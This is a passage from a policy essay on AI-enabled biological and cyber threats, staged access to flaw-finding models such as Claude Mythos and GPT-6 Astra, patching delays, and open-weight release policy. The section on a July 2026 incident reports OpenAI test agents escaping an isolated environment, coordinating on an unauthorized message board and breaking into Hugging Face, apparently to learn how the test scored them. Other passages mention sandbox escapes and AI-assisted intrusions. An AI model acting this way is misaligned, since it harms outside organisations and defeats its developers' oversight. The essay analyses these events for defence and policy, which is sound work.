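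Cleaner indoor air would protect everyone else, including people who refuse to wear a mask. Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs, and Esvelt favours adding lamps that kill germs with a kind of ultraviolet light that seems harmless to people. Evidence from buildings in ordinary use is still limited.

None of these measures has to stop every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once transmission falls by more than two thirds. If cleaner air prevents half of the infections and masks prevent half of the rest, each case leads to an average of 0.75 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. The repeated multiplication that favoured the attacker now helps the defender, because each round of infections is smaller than the last. A more contagious disease is harder to stop. If each person would infect ten others, transmission has to fall by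 more than 90 percent.

Controlling effects of this kind would also help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. Gronvall makes a similar case for spending more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. Such defences also give an attacker very little help, unlike some biological research or a database of dangerous sequences.

Governments have been slow to pay for these defences. The United Kingdom recently created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up the search for medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. SFist reports that the Trump administration has cut some US biodefence funding and left important posts empty. Filters and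 respirators also have to be in place before an outbreak begins, so a government that buys them may leave office long before they prove useful.

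## AI that finds software flaws: giving defenders access first

Attackers often break into computers through vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do things its makers never intended. A defender who finds a vulnerability first can fix it with an update called a patch. Copies of the patch can reach millions of computers within days. This gives software defenders an advantage over people defending against disease, who may need to manufacture a dose of vaccine or medicine for each person.

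AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, and the same model can help attackers or defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with staged access. They release a capability first to vetted users, usually defenders, and to others later or in restricted form. This policy works only if defenders fix enough flaws before attackers get an equally good tool.

### What attackers have done with AI

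In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude did much of the technical work and analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to ask for.

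Three months later Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state backed. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The group had posed as security professionals doing defensive tests, so a company that wants to help only defenders can't rely on what users say about themselves.

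Only the first case involved a lone attacker, and GTG-1002 could presumably have hired more hackers instead of using AI. Some of the successes reported in Claude's output were also false, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers misused, and outsiders can do little to verify them. The harm was theft and extortion, which societies have long withstood. AI let one person harm more victims but did not give that person a way to cause a catastrophe.

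The number of victims still matters. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, explains that most organizations have relied on "attacker scarcity". Skilled hackers were rare and expensive, so few organizations faced serious attacks at once. A small clinic with poor security could be fairly safe because no skilled hacker had time to attack it. If AI makes skilled hacking cheap, the clinic loses this protection even though its computers are no less secure than before.

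Skill may not be what limits most attackers, however. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that some hold back because they fear retaliation, and automation doesn't remove that fear. Many flaws also go unused. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that received an official number in 2026, only about 200 had by mid-November entered the US government's list of those known to be under attack, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The list omits unnoticed attacks, but such a small share suggests that finding more flaws need not increase attacks by as much.

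### A simulated takeover in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far a model can get in attacking a network without human help. It built a simulated company network and divided a complete takeover into 32 steps, which it estimated would take a person two or three working days. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

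The models completed more steps with a larger computing budget. With a tenth of the budget, Opus 4.6 had averaged 9.8 steps, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had averaged 1.7. By May 2026 Mythos Preview had also solved the institute's other simulated network from start to finish, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

An attacker has to complete every step, so small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30 percent chance of finishing would mean succeeding at each step about 96 percent of the time. Raising the success rate at each step to 99.7 percent would give a 90 percent chance of finishing. Defenders used to benefit when an attack needed many steps, because something usually went wrong, but this protects them much less against a model that rarely fails at any one step.

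The test left out much of what makes real attacks difficult. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Who received access first

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). About 50 organizations had access in the first weeks.

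Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare. In May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

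In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organizations to the programme in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organizations whose software was important enough that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not specify in the announcement. Their security matters because an attacker who broke into a partner's account would gain access to the restricted tool.

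Other defenders got less access. Security professionals could apply to a separate verification programme, which let them use Anthropic's public models without some of the usual safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that from August, business customers could have a newer model, Mythos 5, scan their code and give them its findings, but could not use the model directly. That is a sensible compromise, because a criminal could do much less with a list of flaws in one company's code than with a model that can find flaws in anyone's. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and said it was even better at finding vulnerabilities.

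OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra but restricted access to its advanced hacking abilities. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. It began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected organizations and then to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use Astra's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

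This lets the public use Astra for everything else, but it relies on the safeguards to detect dangerous requests. That is hard because a defender and an attacker may ask the same question about the same code. Anthropic calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise. Vetting users avoids some of the problem by judging the person as well as the request, but somebody has to do the vetting, and an honest company may employ a dishonest person.

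Defenders who depend on such a model can also lose access to it. According to Anthropic, the US government once issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These organizations own the code and employ the people who can fix it.

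Open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, has been much slower to repair. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. The figures for 2 November 2026 were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
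| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, and fewer than one in 50 of the possible flaws. The table counts a flaw as patched once a patch exists, though many users may not have installed it.

The gap between flaws found and flaws patched is growing. In September the dashboard showed 421 patches, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. That was 208 more than about eight weeks earlier. Over the same period, the models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. At that pace of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the rest of what Anthropic had already reported.

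VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, calling the result "a staggering failure". It counts only the 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully reconcile the ledger with the dashboard, though some details stay private until a disclosure period ends. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. That is unfair, since the ledger covers only open-source findings that Anthropic handled itself, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217.

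VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it had received from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but they may count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no need to fix it. A volunteer has to read every report to find out which ones matter, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

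VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had patched dangerous flaws before anybody attacked, so we can't tell from it whether the repairs were useful.

Repair is faster where a company can pay people to do it. Business customers using Anthropic's scanning product with a less capable model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Microsoft had released over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools for finding the flaws and helping to fix them. The shortage is mostly of people to check and repair widely used software that no company owns.

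### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why better tools for finding flaws could help attackers at one stage and defenders at another. In their model, a system contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The two sides search independently, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is

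A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them equally hard. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.99 flaws that the defender hasn't found, since the two will rarely find the same one. If each finds 50, the expected number rises to 25. If each finds 99, it falls back to 0.99, because the defender has missed only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

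An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender hasn't found. If each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, the chance that only the attacker finds it is p(1 − p). The chance that only the attacker finds at least one of 100 flaws is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
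|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The defender gains an advantage only very late in the search. At 0.9, the defender has found nine flaws in ten, which most companies would consider excellent, but the attacker still almost certainly has a way in. The risk returns to its original level only when the search is close to complete.

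Staged access is meant to get defenders past the middle of this table before attackers reach it. If defenders find each flaw with probability 0.9 and attackers with probability 0.01, the attackers' chance of holding a useful flaw is 9.5 percent. If attackers then reach 0.9 and defenders have made no further progress, that chance returns to nearly 100 percent, so a head start that ends too early only postpones the danger.

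Real attackers and defenders do not search independently, particularly if they use similar AI models. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws, because the attacker then has fewer that only it knows about. They knew of little overlap in 2019, but it now seems to be increasing. Hackaday reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, has seen several cases in which a second researcher independently discovered a flaw that an AI tool had already found. About 1,650 of Anthropic's findings in open-source software have turned out to be duplicates.

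Finding the same flaws as attackers helps defenders only if they fix those flaws. If an attacker and a defender using similar tools discover the same flaw, and the defender takes three months to patch it, the attacker can exploit it for three months. For this reason, the OpenSSH team decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But companies write new software all the time, and AI helps them write more of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. So checking new code before release, as many Glasswing partners now do with Mythos Preview, matters as much as checking old programs.

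Lohn (2025), *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is a broader survey that collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI might change each one. For example, attackers choose when and whom to strike, but defenders design the networks and can watch what happens inside them. The survey concludes that the field has too many aspects for an overall verdict.

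### Hospitals, power grids and the wait for a patch

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. A hospital that finds a flaw may still be exposed until it installs a patch. Writing the patch took an average of two weeks for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software. The maker of a medical scanner may then have to test the patch before the hospital can install it, and the hospital can't switch off equipment while patients depend on it. For similar reasons, power grid operators often wait for planned maintenance to install patches.

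Finding almost all the flaws does little to protect a hospital that is slow to fix them. In the 100-flaw example, if both sides find 99.9 percent of the flaws but a tenth of the defender's patches remain uninstalled, the attacker can expect to have about ten usable flaws, instead of the 0.1 expected with every patch installed.

Publishing a patch can increase the risk to those who haven't installed it, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Google has found at least one operation in which an AI agent turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). If building the attack takes a day and a hospital needs 60 days to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 59 days. Better tools for finding flaws would not shorten that period, but installing the patch in ten days would cut it to nine.

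Some organizations can install patches quickly. After attackers began using one of the OpenSSH flaws in November, the US government gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished testing them. This would be risky for a hospital, because a faulty patch, like an attack, can put a machine out of service. Devices designed to run for 20 years are even harder to protect, because their makers may stop writing patches long before the owners can afford replacements.

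Attackers can also use a flaw before a patch exists. Help Net Security reports that a group with suspected links to China exploited a flaw in VMware's widely used server management software for more than two months before a fix appeared.

Slow organizations therefore need defences that do not depend on any one patch, such as a second check when people log in, stricter default settings and records that reveal an intruder. If each layer of defence independently stopped 90 percent of attempts, adding three would offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. Real layers often share a weakness, such as the same careless administrator, so the gain would be smaller. A hospital can also limit the harm when everything else fails if it is able to treat patients using paper records for a few days.

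### When the AI system is the attacker

An incident in July 2026 did not fit the assumption behind staged access, that the danger lies in who uses the model. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

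METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers.

No vetting would have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI. It had a legitimate purpose and knew the model better than anyone, and nobody there wanted to attack Hugging Face. Sotos's P already covers accidents, but here it depends on how developers train an agent and what they allow it to reach, which a background check on the user would not reveal. Hundreds of agents also took part in one attack instead of acting independently, so a mistake in a single test had far larger effects than one misbehaving program would have had.

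Preventing such accidents takes different measures: stronger barriers around the test environment, limits on what each agent may do, people or programs that watch for unexpected behaviour, and a quick way to stop everything. These measures restrict machines, so they raise fewer privacy worries than watching people does. They also protect against a malicious user's agent going further than the user intended.

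The incident also complicates the case for wider access. Each additional organization that runs such a model can use it to repair software, but the barriers may fail there too. If OpenAI could not contain its own agents, a water company with a small technical staff may find it harder. Anthropic's security requirements for partners may help, and customers who receive only a model's findings don't have to contain the model.

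Developers have begun to treat this behaviour as a reason to hold back a model. Reuters reports that in September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. According to Kovacs, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 was less prone than before to escape from its test environment. Even with that improvement, a model that thousands of customers run many times a day could escape fairly often.

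### Does staged access favour large firms?

The first partners in Project Glasswing included several of the richest companies in the world. Lohn notes that smaller organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented defenders. The defenders who most needed help were therefore not the first to get it. Corsi and colleagues warn that unequal access to AI can leave some groups unable to defend themselves while others use it against them. The arrangement also lets a private company decide who gets protection first, and the same company sells the scanning service that others may turn to.

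The reply is that large firms make the software smaller organizations use. A small clinic runs Microsoft's operating system, stores records on Amazon's servers and opens websites in Firefox, so it benefits when those companies repair their products, even if it doesn't use Mythos itself. Giving the model to one maker of an operating system may protect more small organizations than giving it to a thousand of those organizations directly. The Linux Foundation was among the first partners, and Anthropic has since committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. In May it also released partners from their initial confidentiality agreements so that they could publish what they found and other companies could learn from it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

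The reply justifies the order in which Anthropic admitted people better than it justifies admitting no one else. Microsoft can't repair a hospital's custom software or a machine the hospital set up badly, and Microsoft's patches do nothing until the hospital installs them. Many small organizations would probably benefit more from paying someone to install updates and replace old equipment than from access to the most capable model.

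Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had been offered them by then. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and said some might release them without safeguards. If that happens, a clinic that has not installed its patches will face attackers who can use such a model without anyone's permission.

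## Open-weight models: capabilities that cannot be recalled

Staged access works only while a developer can decide who uses its model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download them and run or alter the model on suitable hardware. Attackers and defenders get the same access on the same day, and the developer cannot revoke it.

Many businesses already depend on open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies that use them. In August 2026, 60 percent of the American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

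### What a developer gives up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards that fail and withdraw the model, but permanently loses these powers if it publishes the weights. Users can reach a closed model only through the company's own service. Once the weights are public, people can copy the model, pass it on and run it on private computers where nobody monitors what they ask.

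A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Refusals hardly interfered with AISI's hacking tests of two Chinese models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped British and American government testers build attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

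In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Criminals have misused closed models too, but Anthropic can close a criminal's Claude account, while DeepSeek cannot cut off somebody running a downloaded copy.

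Some controls remain after a model is released. The largest models need expensive computers, so a company that rents out computing might notice an abusive customer. But this control weakens quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year or less. Someone making a pathogen still has to obtain DNA, and police can still prosecute. Publishing a dangerous model raises E in the expression E × P × H, and the developer can't lower it again, so society has to rely on the other two terms or on controls outside the model.

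### How far behind open models are

The most capable models have mostly been closed. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed them by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability by testing GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. V4-Pro's lag in long attacks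 may be longer, because in the simulated takeover it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time.

Other estimates fall within the same range. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The Decoder reports an earlier estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, whose study covered models up to February 2026. These groups used different tests, so the small differences between their figures don't show whether the gap is closing.

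The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. If the same were true of Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. AISI also cautions that open models may not follow the usual schedule in matching the unusually large jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI tested only hacking, so its figures are weak evidence about biology.

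### Why the largest developers meet a danger first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why leading developers keep a lead even though every capability spreads. They write the performance p of a model as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computing:

p = f(i).

The function rises over time because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computing. A given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The largest spenders benefit too, so they stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

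The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall very fast. Training a program to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that continues, and the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost falls by a factor of 16 every two years. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $6 million in two years and $400,000 in four.

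A group with $400,000 would therefore have to wait four years to train that model itself. If another developer published the weights of an equally good model after four months, the group could use it then without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues likewise write that publishing weights lets others overcome the investment barrier, and that nobody can reverse the publication.

The leaders' head start is most useful where defenders can fix flaws that attackers would later exploit. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Attackers who later get an equally good model won't be able to exploit those bugs in updated browsers. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude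 Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla also credits its own better techniques for directing AI models, so access alone might have achieved less.

Biology is different because an attacker who can already make a dangerous pathogen doesn't need a better model, and a defender with a better model still has to protect millions of people. Pilz and colleagues accept that superior models may not be enough to defend against such attacks. The leading developer's head start is then useful only as time to build other defences, and that time is wasted if the developer overlooks the danger or keeps quiet about it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want the largest developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find with governments.

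### A timeline for a dangerous capability

Suppose a closed model can find and exploit serious software flaws, and its developer gives it first to selected defenders. They take 60 days to find a particular flaw and two weeks to write the patch, and a hospital needs another 60 days to install it. With months of 30 days, AISI's range gives this timeline:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Selected defenders receive the closed model |
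| 60 | They find the flaw |
| 74 | They release a patch |
| 120 | An equally capable open model appears, if the lag is four months |
| 134 | The hospital finishes installing the patch |
| 210 | An equally capable open model appears, if the lag is seven months |

The hospital is exposed for two weeks if the lag is four months, but finishes 76 days early if it is seven. The result also depends on who gets access and when. If the flaw is in software whose maker joins the programme 60 days late, as many of Anthropic's partners did, the hospital finishes on day 194, which is 74 days too late with a four-month lag and only 16 days early with a seven-month lag.

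Slower defences would not be ready by either date. The American rules on DNA screening take about 11 months to come fully into effect. If the capability were biological and the government issued such rules on day 0, the open model would still arrive four to seven months before they fully applied. The volunteers who maintain open-source software already have years of repairs waiting, so they would miss both dates too.

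Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders on 7 April 2026, so the measured lag implies that an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between early August and early November. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but that model was probably less capable at hacking. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in a timed test, compared with 247 for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

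An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for a particular attack, not the best one. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet delivered them to users. The researchers did this for six releases of Firefox, which has an unusually good record of fixing flaws. So preparing for an open model means delivering fixes quickly as well as finding flaws.

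### Restricting what favours attack

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that both favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. A tool that helps petty fraudsters more than their victims might favour attack, but it would not be restricted, because it would not cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, a government could encourage open models that check new code for flaws and forbid the release of one that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen.

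The best argument for the rule is that a government can reverse a decision to hold back a model, but not a decision to let a developer publish one. If it holds back a harmless model, the developer can publish it later, and people lose some months of benefit. But if it allows the release of a model that makes pandemics easier to cause, nobody can recall the copies.

The rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. An ability to work out why a laboratory experiment failed helps both vaccine researchers and attackers, and publishing the weights makes it available to both. A restriction in one country also does little if a developer elsewhere releases an equivalent model. The rule is easier to apply to narrow tools, or to dangerous knowledge that a developer can leave out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving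 out material on hacking was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though not a perfect one.

### Putting the effort into defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make protection easier, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. His best reason is that air filters protect people without anyone having to decide who is trustworthy. Restrictions need an authority to enforce them, and that authority could become dangerous.

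But there may be no good defence against some attacks, or none ready in time. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin considered a fallback in case milder rules, such as legal liability for harm, proved too weak. Governments would gain the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin is more wary of central power than most people in this debate, so his willingness to consider such drastic collective control suggests that defensive acceleration alone may not be enough for the worst cases.

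Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues for using that time to prepare rather than trying to stop the capability from spreading. As costs fall, more people can build a model of any given ability, so preventing its spread would take increasingly intrusive control. The sixteenfold fall in costs in the example above supports her argument, since a rule that at first covered a handful of companies might soon have to cover thousands.

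The buffer may be too short to rely on. Four to seven months is enough to repair a browser but not to put respirators in every hospital. Publishing weights also shortens the buffer, so anyone who accepts Toner's argument has a reason to want developers to delay releasing a dangerous model. Restricting access would then support the defences, and the restriction would only have to be temporary.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, sorts preparations into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these might be prosecuting the people who plan it, separating the grid's controls from the internet, and restoring power quickly. Such measures work whichever model the attacker uses, so they remain useful when governments can no longer keep track of every developer. However,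 a remedy requires that enough of society still works to provide it. Hospitals and power companies would also pay for many of these measures, although somebody else published the model.

### The case for openness

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. It would concentrate power, create single points of failure, and deny defenders tools they need. They also doubt that the model is the best place to stop misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail provider can check for suspicious links and senders.

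The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports them. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. A defender with its own copy of a model can also keep private data in-house, and no company or government can cut off its access. Users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had no such protection when the US government ordered the company to suspend it.

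Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, replied that Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If both sides receive the same tool on the same day, the side that acts faster benefits first. This argument is strong while both sides are still searching for flaws, but weaker where defenders have already fixed most of the flaws such a tool can find.

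The worry about concentrated power also has a good answer, because wide access doesn't require published weights. A company can let millions of people use a closed model and still ban those who misuse it. Competition among suppliers would limit any one company's control over its customers, but governments could still pressure all of them. In the extreme case, the few who hold the best closed models might use them to seize power, and open models would give everyone else some counterweight.

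That counterweight would be smaller than advocates of openness sometimes imply. Because of the performance effect, a developer with far more chips than anyone else can run more copies of its models and build a better one next, even if it releases every model with a delay of a few months. Openness therefore does less to prevent a monopoly on the newest capabilities than on older ones.

The argument for openness is weakest for pandemic pathogens. One attacker may be enough to start a pandemic, and giving every vaccine laboratory a copy of the model won't prevent the first thousand infections. The benefits of openness may well outweigh the extra harm for most hacking, because victims can usually recover and defenders can use the same model to repair their systems.

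### When nobody knows which side a model helps

A developer often has to decide whether to release a model's weights before anyone can measure whether the model helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer can differ between uses. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding known types of flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8) but much worse at building attacks (54.4 percent against 78.0). These scores seem to favour defence, because a defender only has to find and fix a flaw, while an attacker has to exploit it. Yet the Firefox experiment used the same model for attack. The balance could be different again in biology, and a hacking test would not reveal it.

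*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. This standard is sensible, and under it the first open model with a dangerous ability matters far more than the tenth. But once one developer has published such a model, the others can truthfully say that their own releases add little risk, so the least careful developer sets the level of risk for everyone.

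Waiting is often worthwhile when it is unknown whether a model's benefits outweigh its harms, even if the danger is fairly unlikely. As an invented example, suppose a release brings one unit of benefit a month for two years, and there is a 10 percent chance that it also does five units of harm a month. Publishing at once has an expected value of 24 − 12 = 12 units. If the developer first spends two months on a test that reliably reveals the danger, and publishes only a safe model, the expected value is 0.9 × 22, or about 20 units. Even if the test misses half of the dangerous models, the expected value is about 15. The advantage of waiting disappears if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. If the possible harm is a pandemic, a much smaller chance of it would justify waiting.

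A developer about to publish a model's weights should test the model as a determined attacker would use it, with its refusals removed, because some people will use that version. The developer can also offer the model as a monitored service first, and publish the weights once defenders have had time to act. If one use is much safer than the rest, the developer can publish a narrower model built for that use. For example, Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web. A narrow model can still be misused, but releasing it makes fewer unrelated abilities available.

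### What governments and developers require

The American government asks less of American open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released, than of closed ones. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the government's August 2026 framework sets up voluntary pre-release testing for the closed models most capable of hacking, but exempts open models made by American companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, but had not restricted it.

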